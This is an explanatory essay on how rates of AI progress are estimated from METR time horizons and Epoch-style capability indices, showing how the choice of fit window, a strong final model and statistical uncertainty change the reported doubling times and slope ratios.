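# Time windows and trend breaks in measures of AI progress

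## How a rate of AI progress is read off a trend line

Researchers usually measure the rate of AI progress by scoring models on a test, plotting the scores against the models' release dates, and fitting a line through the points. The slope of the line is the rate. Most published claims about the pace of AI progress, or about a change in that pace, are based on such a line.

Published rates differ a good deal, even when they come from one organisation. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Progress may well have sped up in between, but the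 two trend lines also cover different dates, which affects their slopes.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, and the longest take around 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had no usable human time and estimated one.

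AI agents (a model plus software that lets it run commands) then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Agents mostly succeed on short tasks and mostly fail on long ones. To turn this pattern into one number per model, the researchers fitted a curve of success against task length:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The model's time horizon is therefore h, the skilled-human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time.

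The parameter β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Together with the 50% horizon h, it determines the horizon at any other success rate. In a March note, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), or h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. The length of the horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate, but its growth rate did not, at least in the 2025 data. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

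The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate can vary widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

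### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over a long period. A weak model and a very weak one both score 0%, two strong ones both score close to 100%, and models improve so fast that few benchmarks separate them for more than a year or two. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

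It relies on overlap. If models A and B both took an easy benchmark, and B and C both took a hard one, then B's two scores link A to C, although A and C never sat the same test. The formula is a close relative of METR's:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper one. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

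A computer estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch then shifts and stretches the results so that GPT-5 scores 150 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

This calculation does not use release dates, so if the index rises steadily over time, that pattern is not built into the method.

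### Which models go on the line

Analysts usually fit the line only to frontier models, meaning those that scored higher at release than every earlier model. Claude Fable 5.2 joined the frontier with a record score of 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A developer's flagship does not always qualify. Claude Opus 4, for example, came out about a month after OpenAI's o3 and scored below it on both the ECI and METR's time horizon.

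The trend line includes only frontier models because developers also release small, cheap models. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-5 stands at 2.65, GPT-4o mini scored 1.66 in the summer of 2024. That was barely above GPT-4's score from March 2023 (1.60) and below that of GPT-4o (1.77), which was already on sale. If the line included every model, it would bend up or down with the number of small models released in a given year instead of tracking the best model released by each date.

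A trend line fitted only to frontier models rests on few points. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models and counted 11 of them as state of the art. It left out some others because they had been far from the frontier at release. METR does not measure every release, and a model it has not measured cannot appear on its frontier, however good it is. In May 2026 its list still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

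### Slope and doubling time

Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It reaches two hours after seven months, four after fourteen, and sixteen after twenty-eight. On an ordinary chart, these points form a curve that stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, and the early models are impossible to tell apart. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, and the points fall on a straight line.

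Exponential growth means H = H₀ × e^(bt), where H₀ is the horizon at the start and t is now the time since then. Taking logarithms gives ln H = ln H₀ + bt, a straight line with slope b. METR tested whether the horizon grows this way by fitting exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to data on models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

Real points scatter, so analysts choose the line by least squares. They take the intercept and slope that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. With y for the logarithm of a model's horizon, t for its release date, and a bar for the average over all models in the fit, the slope is

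b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The horizon doubles each time bt increases by ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / b, or about 0.693 / b. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249), which corresponds to a slope of about 1.19 per year.

The least-squares slope can differ from the slope of a line joining the first and last points. In METR's January 2026 figures, the first GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has 320. That is a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, which works out to 151 days per doubling. METR's fit to its models released since 2023 gives 131 days. The difference comes from the models in between, including the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its horizon was 3.6 minutes, compared with about 10 on a straight line between the two endpoints, and a low point early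 in the period makes the fitted line steeper. The least-squares formula multiplies each model's score by its distance in time from the average release date, so the earliest and latest models affect the slope most and one released near that date barely changes it.

The slope is still more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easier for AI than other tasks of the same human length, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic axis, this raises all the points by about the same amount and barely changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues gave this as their reason for trusting the trend more than the individual values, and a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports them. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but every variation of the analysis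 changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The argument assumes that the error is similar for short and long tasks. If METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, the slope would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Doubling times convert into yearly growth by the formula 2^(12/T), with T in months.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
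|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 100 times |

The same change looks larger or smaller depending on the column. Shortening the doubling time from four months to 3.6 raises the yearly growth factor from 8 to 10, but it raises the trend line's slope on a log scale by only 11%. Halving the doubling time from seven months to 3.5 doubles the slope and squares the yearly growth factor, from about 3.3 to almost 11. The essay *METR Time Horizons* sensibly describes that halving as "twice as fast in log space".

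### What counts as acceleration

For a quantity that grows exponentially, acceleration means that b rises, so the line on the logarithmic axis gets steeper and the doubling time gets shorter. Larger gains in hours are not enough, because they also occur when the doubling time is constant. If the doubling time stays at seven months, a one-hour horizon grows by one hour in the next seven months, and a sixteen-hour horizon grows by sixteen. When releases are evenly spaced, each new record on an unchanged exponential is the largest gain in hours so far, so a report of "the biggest jump yet" does not show whether the pace has changed.

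In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5, a gain of 93 minutes in 113 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a gain of 106 minutes in 109 days. The second gain is larger in minutes, but it multiplied the horizon by only 1.5, compared with 1.8 for the first, so on these numbers growth was slower. These figures don't establish a slowdown, though, because METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Conversely, when horizons were a few seconds long, the doubling time could have halved without anyone noticing a difference in practice.

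The ECI can be plotted without taking a logarithm because capability plays the same role in Epoch's formula as the logarithm of the horizon does in METR's. A straight line on the ECI therefore means steady progress, as a straight line does on METR's logarithmic chart. Ho and colleagues checked the link on models that had both scores and found that capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. With that conversion, a steady gain of ten points a year would mean the horizon quadruples every year.

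A doubling time for the ECI itself would make no sense, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. The slope in points per year is arbitrary too. If Epoch had set its two reference models 40 points apart instead of 20, every slope would be twice as large. The slope ratio, which is the rate after some date divided by the rate before it, would stay the same, and a ratio above 1 means acceleration. This assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale, which the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes.

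### Choices made before the fit

A published doubling time depends on which model comes first in the fit, which comes last, and whether the line may bend. The choice of first model alone can change the result by a factor of two. METR's January 2026 figures give doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days for lines that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Analysts tend to end the line at the newest model they have measured, but this choice matters too, because a point at the end of the line affects the slope more than one near the middle, and the newest model's time horizon is usually among the least certain.

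Fitting one straight line assumes a constant rate of progress. If progress did speed up partway through, the line's slope averages the slower and faster rates. Ho and colleagues fitted frontier models with and without a bend, on their original scale. One straight line gave 0.55 units a year. When they allowed one bend and estimated its date from the data, the bend fell in April 2024, with a rate of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after.

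## How the start and end dates change the fitted rate

METR's published doubling times range from 89 to 212 days. New models and a revised task set account for part of that range. Much of the rest comes from the window, which is the span between the first and last release dates in the fit.

### METR's published rates

Kwa and colleagues drew the first trend line through 13 frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and got 212 days. They added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but very few models supported this. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's original horizons by release date. Only six models on that list set a record between January 2024 and February 2025:

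- GPT-4o, 9.2 minutes
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.7 minutes
- o1-preview, 22.0 minutes
- the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29.6 minutes
- o1, 41.1 minutes
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56.1 minutes

A least-squares line through these six gives a doubling time of about 120 days.

Fits that start in 2023 show hardly any speed-up. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis without the tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, and found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. The horizons in *AI Doubling Rate*, which cover all the tasks, agree even more closely, with doubling times of about 210 days from 2023 and 212 days from 2019. But progress after 2023 was uneven. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the record horizon rose only from 5.4 minutes to 9.2, a doubling time of 18 months. It then doubled every four months over the six models that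 followed. A fit from 2023 averages the slow and fast periods, and the result happens to be close to the long-run rate.

In January 2026, METR used its revised tasks to estimate doubling times of 197 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. It had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its longest series combines their old scores with new ones for 11 later frontier models. METR gave no separate figure for 2025, but four of its re-estimated models set time horizon records that year: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). A line through them gives a doubling time of about 120 days, so a later start does not always produce a faster rate. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, but this hardly changed the fit from 2023, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts at about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

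Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon of public models was doubling every 3.6 months on an updated task set. The recent models include GPT-6 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The 3.6-month figure can only describe a recent part of the series. The horizon has grown from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to as much as 27 hours for public models on the new tasks. That is about 15 doublings in seven and three-quarter years, or one every six months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since GPT-2, it would now be around 40,000 hours.

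A rate of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is faster than METR's January rate from 2023 (131 days) and slower than its January rate from 2024 (89 days). Someone could therefore use the new figure to argue that progress has sped up or slowed down, depending on which older figure they compare it with.

| Source | Window | Frontier models | Doubling time | Same window, METR's first task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
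| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to February 2025 | 13 | 212 days | (first task set) |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | 14 | 197 days | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to November 2025 | 11 | 131 days | 165 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to November 2025 | 9 | 89 days | 109 days |
| Line through METR's January figures | February to November 2025 | 4 | about 120 days | – |
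| Metavert, October 2026, on METR's corrected fit | 2023 to 2026 | – | about 129 days | – |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | – | about 110 days | – |

### Why distant models dominate the slope

The least-squares slope is an average. Take any two models in the fit and join them with a straight line on the logarithmic chart. That line has its own slope. Do the same for every possible pair, and the fitted slope is the weighted average of all these slopes, where the weight of each pair is the square of the time between the two models:

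b = Σ (tⱼ − tᵢ)² × bᵢⱼ / Σ (tⱼ − tᵢ)²

Here bᵢⱼ is the slope of the line joining models i and j, and both sums run over all pairs. A pair released four years apart gets sixteen times the weight of a pair released one year apart.

Suppose there are only three models, released in years 0, 4 and 5. The horizon doubles twice a year for the first four years and four times in the last year. The pairs are:

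- the first and second models, with a slope of 2 doublings a year and a weight of 16
- the second and third, with a slope of 4 and a weight of 1
- the first and third, with a slope of 2.4 and a weight of 25

The weighted average is 96/42, or about 2.3 doublings a year. Progress was twice as fast in the last year as in the earlier ones, but the only pair of points that covers just that year has 1/42 of the weight.

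METR's data from March 2025 are a more extreme case. *AI Doubling Rate* lists 11 models that set a record between 2019 and February 2025, and a line fitted to them gives a doubling time of 212 days, the same as the published figure. Of the 55 pairs these models form, the 27 that include a model from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5) carry 95% of the weight in the fitted slope, and the 15 among the six models released from May 2024 onwards carry 0.6%. If progress had sped up sharply in 2024, a fit starting in 2019 could hardly have shown it by March 2025.

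The same arithmetic explains why METR's January update shortened the doubling time since 2023 but barely changed the one since 2019. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days because the three oldest models kept their old scores, and pairs of models that include them carry most of the weight in the fit.

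### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases models at even intervals for seven years. The horizon doubles every seven months for the first five years (1.71 doublings per year) and every four months for the last two (3 doublings per year).

How much the last two years count depends on how many pairs span them. Growth in a given month enters the slope through every pair with one model before that month and one after it. A month in the middle of the window lies inside many pairs, including the widest ones, whereas a month near the end lies only inside pairs that include one of the last few models. For a long, evenly spaced series, the weight on growth at a point s of the way through the window is 6s(1 − s). This is highest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. Adding up the weights over the final fraction f of the window gives

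weight of the final stretch = f²(3 − 2f)

When the faster trend covers the last two years of a seven-year window, f = 2/7 and the faster slope gets a weight of about 0.20. The fitted slope is therefore 0.80 × 1.71 + 0.20 × 3, or about 1.97 doublings a year. This gives a doubling time of 6.1 months, although the horizon has been doubling every four months for two years.

The weight of a new period in the fit grows slowly at first. One year after the change, the faster rate has a weight of only 7%, and a fit from the beginning of the data gives a doubling time of 6.6 months. The fitted doubling time is 5.7 months after three years and still 5.1 months after five, when the faster period makes up half of the window.

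Starting the window later has a much quicker effect. All of these fits use the same seven-year series and end on the same day:

| Window | Share of the weight on the fast period | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All seven years | 20% | 6.1 months |
| Last four years | 50% | 5.1 months |
| Last three years | 74% | 4.5 months |
| Last two years | 100% | 4.0 months |

Each of these fits is the correct least-squares line for its window. The doubling times in METR's January figures shorten in the same way as the start moves from 2019 to 2024. Either a single sharp change in the rate or a gradual rise from year to year would produce that pattern.

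In Epoch AI's index, a second example, a single straight line rises 0.55 units a year, while the rates before and after April 2024 were 0.352 and 0.689. A weighted average of those two rates equals 0.55 when the later one has a weight of 59%. In an evenly spaced series, the later rate gets that weight when the fast period fills a little over half of the window. The single line is closer to the recent rate here than in the seven-year example because the bend comes earlier in the window.

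### What one strong model at the end does

Faster growth in the last few months of the window has little effect on the fitted rate, because it raises only the last few models' scores, and only slightly. Faster growth in the middle has more effect because it raises the score of every later model. But if the last model scores far above the line, for whatever reason, that one score raises the fitted rate a lot, because no later models offset it.

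Adding a new model changes the slope by

change in b = e × (tₙ − t̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where e is how far the new model lies above the old line on the logarithmic scale, tₙ is its release date, and t̄ and the sum include the new model. The denominator grows quickly as the window gets longer, so a long fit barely moves. For n evenly spaced models, a last model with twice the horizon that the old line predicted adds 6/(n(n + 1)) doublings per interval between releases.

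Suppose a new frontier model comes out every three months, scores double every four months, and the newest model scores twice what the trend line predicted. In a one-year window with five models, that result lowers the fitted doubling time from 4.0 months to 3.2. The fitted doubling time is 3.7 months in a two-year window with nine models and 3.96 months in a seven-year window with 29.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much a strong last model can change the fitted rate. According to the update log on METR's time-horizon page, METR published a horizon of 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025 and added Opus 4.5 a month later, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. The two models had come out five days apart. The doubling time from o3 (94 minutes in April 2025) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 247 days, slower than the long-run rate. From o3 to Opus 4.5, it was 137 days, close to the fastest rates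 anyone had proposed. METR's newest figures therefore supported a slowdown in early December, but no longer did once Opus 4.5 was added later that month.

The least-squares fit from 2023 changed much less. Without Opus 4.5, the frontier models on METR's first task set give a doubling time of about 173 days, and the fitted line reaches a time horizon of 169 minutes in late November 2025. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 1.7 times as long, and including it shortens the doubling time to the 165 days that METR published.

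Adding several new models can change the fitted rate more than adding one. On those first tasks, a line fitted from 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 gives a doubling time of about 210 days. Adding the next nine months of models shortened it to 165 days, while the doubling time fitted from 2019 fell only from 212 days to 196. So the conclusion that the pace since 2023 matched the long-run pace was correct in March 2025 but out of date by the end of the year, even though the starting date and the tasks were the same.

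The last model's horizon is also often the hardest to estimate. In its March 2026 note, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks, and at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. In a one-year window with five evenly spaced models, a difference of that size at the last point is enough to change the fitted doubling time from four months to five. A correction METR made that month had a similar effect. It lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less, which flattened the fitted line a little.

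An exceptional model affects the fitted slope less as newer ones come out, because it moves towards the middle of the window, where a single point has little effect. A fit that ends on a record-breaking release is therefore fairly unstable, and analysts tend to publish just then because a record prompts them to make a new chart.

### Average pace, current pace and forecasts

The long window is the right one for measuring the average pace of AI progress in recent years. METR's fit from 2019 has kept the doubling time between 196 and 212 days through two task sets and nine months of new models. The oldest models limit how much new ones can change this estimate, so it is stable but a poor guide to how fast time horizons are growing today.

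Measuring the current pace calls for a window of only recent models, but a short window has few points, which makes the estimate noisy. One compromise is to split the series by calendar year. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put METR's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point.

These yearly figures depend on where each year begins. On METR's original horizons, the best model at the start of 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo, at 8.5 minutes, and the best at the end was o1, at 41.1 minutes. A line between the two gives a doubling time of 174 days, close to Greenblatt's figure. But GPT-4 Turbo had come out in November 2023, and no model beat it until GPT-4o in May 2024. Starting from GPT-4o instead gives 95 days. Only the first calculation includes the six months without a new record. I would favour it for describing a year's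 progress, because those months are part of the pace.

For 2025, the doubling time from o1 to GPT-5 (138 minutes in August) was 140 days, again close to Greenblatt's estimate. Much of that gain came with o3. From o3 to GPT-5, the doubling time on the same tasks was 204 days, about the historical rate, and Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump at o3 followed by a return to the old pace. METR's later revision of its tasks weakened that reading, because the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 on the revised tasks was 137 days.

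Forecasts are harder, since the analyst has to decide how long the recent rate will last, and no choice of window can settle that. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, somewhere between the historical rate and that year's. The choice matters a great deal even over one year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extending METR's three January rates from that point to the end of 2026 gives very different results:

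| Rate taken from | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit from 2019 | 197 days | 22 hours |
| Fit from 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Fit from 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of AI time horizons for the end of 2026 that Cotra abandoned within weeks. In mid-January the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent rate might be faster than the long-run one, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, and in early March corrected it to around 12, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By then Cotra's guess for the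 end of the year was over 100 hours. The first forecast relied mostly on the 2019–2025 rate, and the second is about what a fit starting in 2024 gives.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours does not show which of them is right, because it comes from new and harder tasks, and a horizon measured on one task set is not directly comparable with a forecast made on another.

Earlier forecasts can be checked more cleanly, and they do not consistently favour one window. In May 2024, the GPT-4 to GPT-4o window alone would have given a doubling time of 18 months. Extended to February 2025, that rate predicts a horizon of 13 minutes, while the long-run rate from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a doubling about every 210 days, predicts 24 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, so both forecasts were too low, and the one from the short window was further off.

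A year later the short window predicted better. In April 2025 the six latest records gave a doubling time of 120 days, and the whole series gave 212. Starting from o3's time horizon of 121 minutes on METR's revised tasks, the faster rate predicts about 11 hours by early February 2026 and the slower one about 5. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, almost exactly matches the slower rate's prediction.

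The short window gave a poor forecast in 2024 because the pace changed just after the window closed, and a good one in 2025 because the pace continued. Someone fitting a line at the time could not have known which would happen. A forecast that gives a single doubling time without its window leaves out the assumption that matters most. Forecasts are more useful when forecasters extend the trends from several windows, as in the table above, and say which one they believe and why.

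## Estimating a rate from a few recent models

A line fitted to the few frontier models in a short window could easily have come out steeper or flatter. The standard error of the slope measures this uncertainty as the typical distance between the fitted slope and the true one.

### The standard error of a slope

Every model scores a little above or below the trend for reasons unrelated to the overall pace, such as an unusually large training run or a set of tests that happens to suit it. Call the typical size of these deviations σ, the scatter. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores, in which each model's weight is its distance from the average release date divided by Σ(t − t̄)². If the deviations are independent of one another, their variances add up, and the result simplifies to

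standard error of b = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

The error therefore depends on how much the models scatter and on how widely their release dates spread. For n evenly spaced models over a span T, the gap between neighbours is T/(n − 1), and the sum under the root becomes

Σ(t − t̄)² = T² n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))

For a long series, this sum is close to T²n/12. Testing four times as many models in the same window only halves the standard error. Lengthening the window helps much more, because it spreads the dates further apart and brings in more models. At a steady release pace, the sum grows with the cube of the window's length, so halving the window multiplies the standard error by √8, or about 2.8. The factor is a little smaller in very short series, such as 2.5 when a window shrinks from eleven models to six.

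### Six models in one year

Suppose six frontier models are released at even intervals over a year, and the fitted rate is three doublings a year. Their time horizons scatter around the fitted line by half a doubling, so a typical model lands about 40% above the line or 30% below it. The squared deviations of the release dates from their mean, in years, sum to 6 × 7 / (12 × 5) = 0.7. The square root of that is 0.84, so the standard error of the fitted rate is 0.5 / 0.84, or about 0.6 doublings a year.

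With a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same six points, and fitting the intercept and slope leaves only four independent deviations. Student's t-distribution corrects for this by raising the multiplier to 2.78. The interval then runs from about 1.3 to 4.7 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 2.6 to 9 months. That range includes both four and seven months, so the data from these six models can't show whether the doubling time changed from one to the other.

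Keeping the same release pace, scatter and fitted rate, longer windows narrow the interval quickly:

| Window | Models | 95% interval, doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.6 to 4.4 months |
| 2 years | 11 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.4 to 4.9 months |
| 1 year | 6 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 2.6 to 9 months |
| 7 months | 4 | −1.8 to 7.8 | 1.5 months to no growth at all |

METR's data from 2024 come close to the one-year row. Between May 2024 and February 2025, six models set records on its first task set, with a doubling time of 120 days, or three doublings a year. Their scatter around the trend was about 0.27 of a doubling, less than in the example, but the 95% interval is still wide, from 87 to 191 days. It just excludes the long-run doubling time of 212 days, which looks like decent evidence of a speed-up if the formula's assumptions hold.

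### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formula assumes that each model deviates from the trend independently. Models from one developer rarely do, because a company reuses its data, its training methods and sometimes the underlying model from one release to the next. If one release lands above the line, the next probably will too. A gradual drift in these deviations can look like part of the slope, and it makes the points look smooth, so the analyst underestimates the scatter. If the correlation between deviations is 0.5 for neighbouring models, 0.25 for models two releases apart, and so on, the true error of the slope for six evenly spaced models is about 1.6 times what the formula gives. In the example above, the interval would widen to roughly 0.4 to 5.6 doublings a year.

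Fitting only frontier models also hides some scatter. A model that scores below an earlier one drops out of the fit, so the remaining points always rise and look more orderly than the full set of releases.

Each score also has its own error. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model on its index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval is as wide as about four months of progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) and o3 (147.1) came out about two weeks apart, and their intervals overlap.

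When such errors are independent, they appear in the scatter, so the formula already counts them. Errors that several models share move neighbouring points together, so they don't appear in the scatter and the formula leaves them out. The newest model's error is often the largest because a record-holder scores close to the maximum on many benchmarks. A one-point mistake in a benchmark score changes a model's estimated capability about five times as much at 95% as at 50%.

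Finally, analysts often choose the window after seeing the data. The six METR models above start just after six months without a record. Adding the previous record-holder, GPT-4 Turbo, lengthens the fitted doubling time from 120 days to 162 and changes the 95% interval to 115 to 274 days, which includes the long-run rate. Neither start date is wrong, but the interval assumes the date was fixed in advance, so it isn't valid if someone picked the first date because progress looks fast from there. The same problem arises when someone scans several windows for the most striking one. If the rate has not changed, a single window has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly faster than the true rate, and five separate windows have a 12% chance of at least one such result.

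### The Mythos Preview slope ratios

All of these problems arise in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research, and the company looks for a doubling of the pace. To detect this, it introduced its own version of Epoch AI's index in the model's system card, the developer's document on a model's tests and risks. This Anthropic ECI, or AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests and models link the internal and public scores, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

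Anthropic kept only models that advanced its own frontier and fitted a line with one bend, or breakpoint. It placed the breakpoint at each of the three preceding frontier models in turn and divided the later rate by the earlier one. The card's text gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 for this slope ratio. A summary page called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the rates from the card's chart, in points a year. In the last two columns below, the later segment includes the model at the breakpoint.

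| Breakpoint | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio | Models in later segment | Time they span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 4 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 | 4½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2 | 2 months |

Every later segment ends with Mythos Preview, so the three ratios are not separate pieces of evidence. Adding Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to the earlier segment hardly changes its rate, so there was no sign of a bend before Mythos Preview. The ratios differ mostly because each fit spreads the same high score over a different length of time. A model 5.8 points above the old line adds about 35 points a year to the rate if the gain took two months, and about 12 if it took six.

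With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later rate depends on two models released 61 days apart. A line fits any two points exactly, so the error in the rate can be estimated only from the uncertainty of the scores. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. If both scores are that uncertain, the standard error of the rate between them is 14 points a year, nearly as large as the rate before Mythos Preview.

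That estimate is probably too low. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so for a simple average, their results vary only about half as much as results from freshly drawn sets of benchmarks would. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty and noted that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely.

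Scores also change after publication, sometimes together, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and tests. Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June and Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in Anthropic's July card. By September, Anthropic had revised these scores to 159.5 and 160.7, though neither model had changed. Shifts of this size are within the published intervals, but Mythos 5's 1.8-point drop is more than a month of progress at the old rate, which is large relative to a later segment of two or three models that spans only a few months.

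The figure of 4.28 may also overstate the ratio. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Substack essay, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, about three times the earlier rate. A rate of 67.4 would require a gain of 11 points. The fitted line does not have to pass through either score, and over two months a three-point difference changes the annual rate a great deal. The rate also depends heavily on the announcement date. The same eight-point gain would be 32 points a year over three months and more than 90 over one month.

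### Where Opus 4.7 landed

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead of the trend, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

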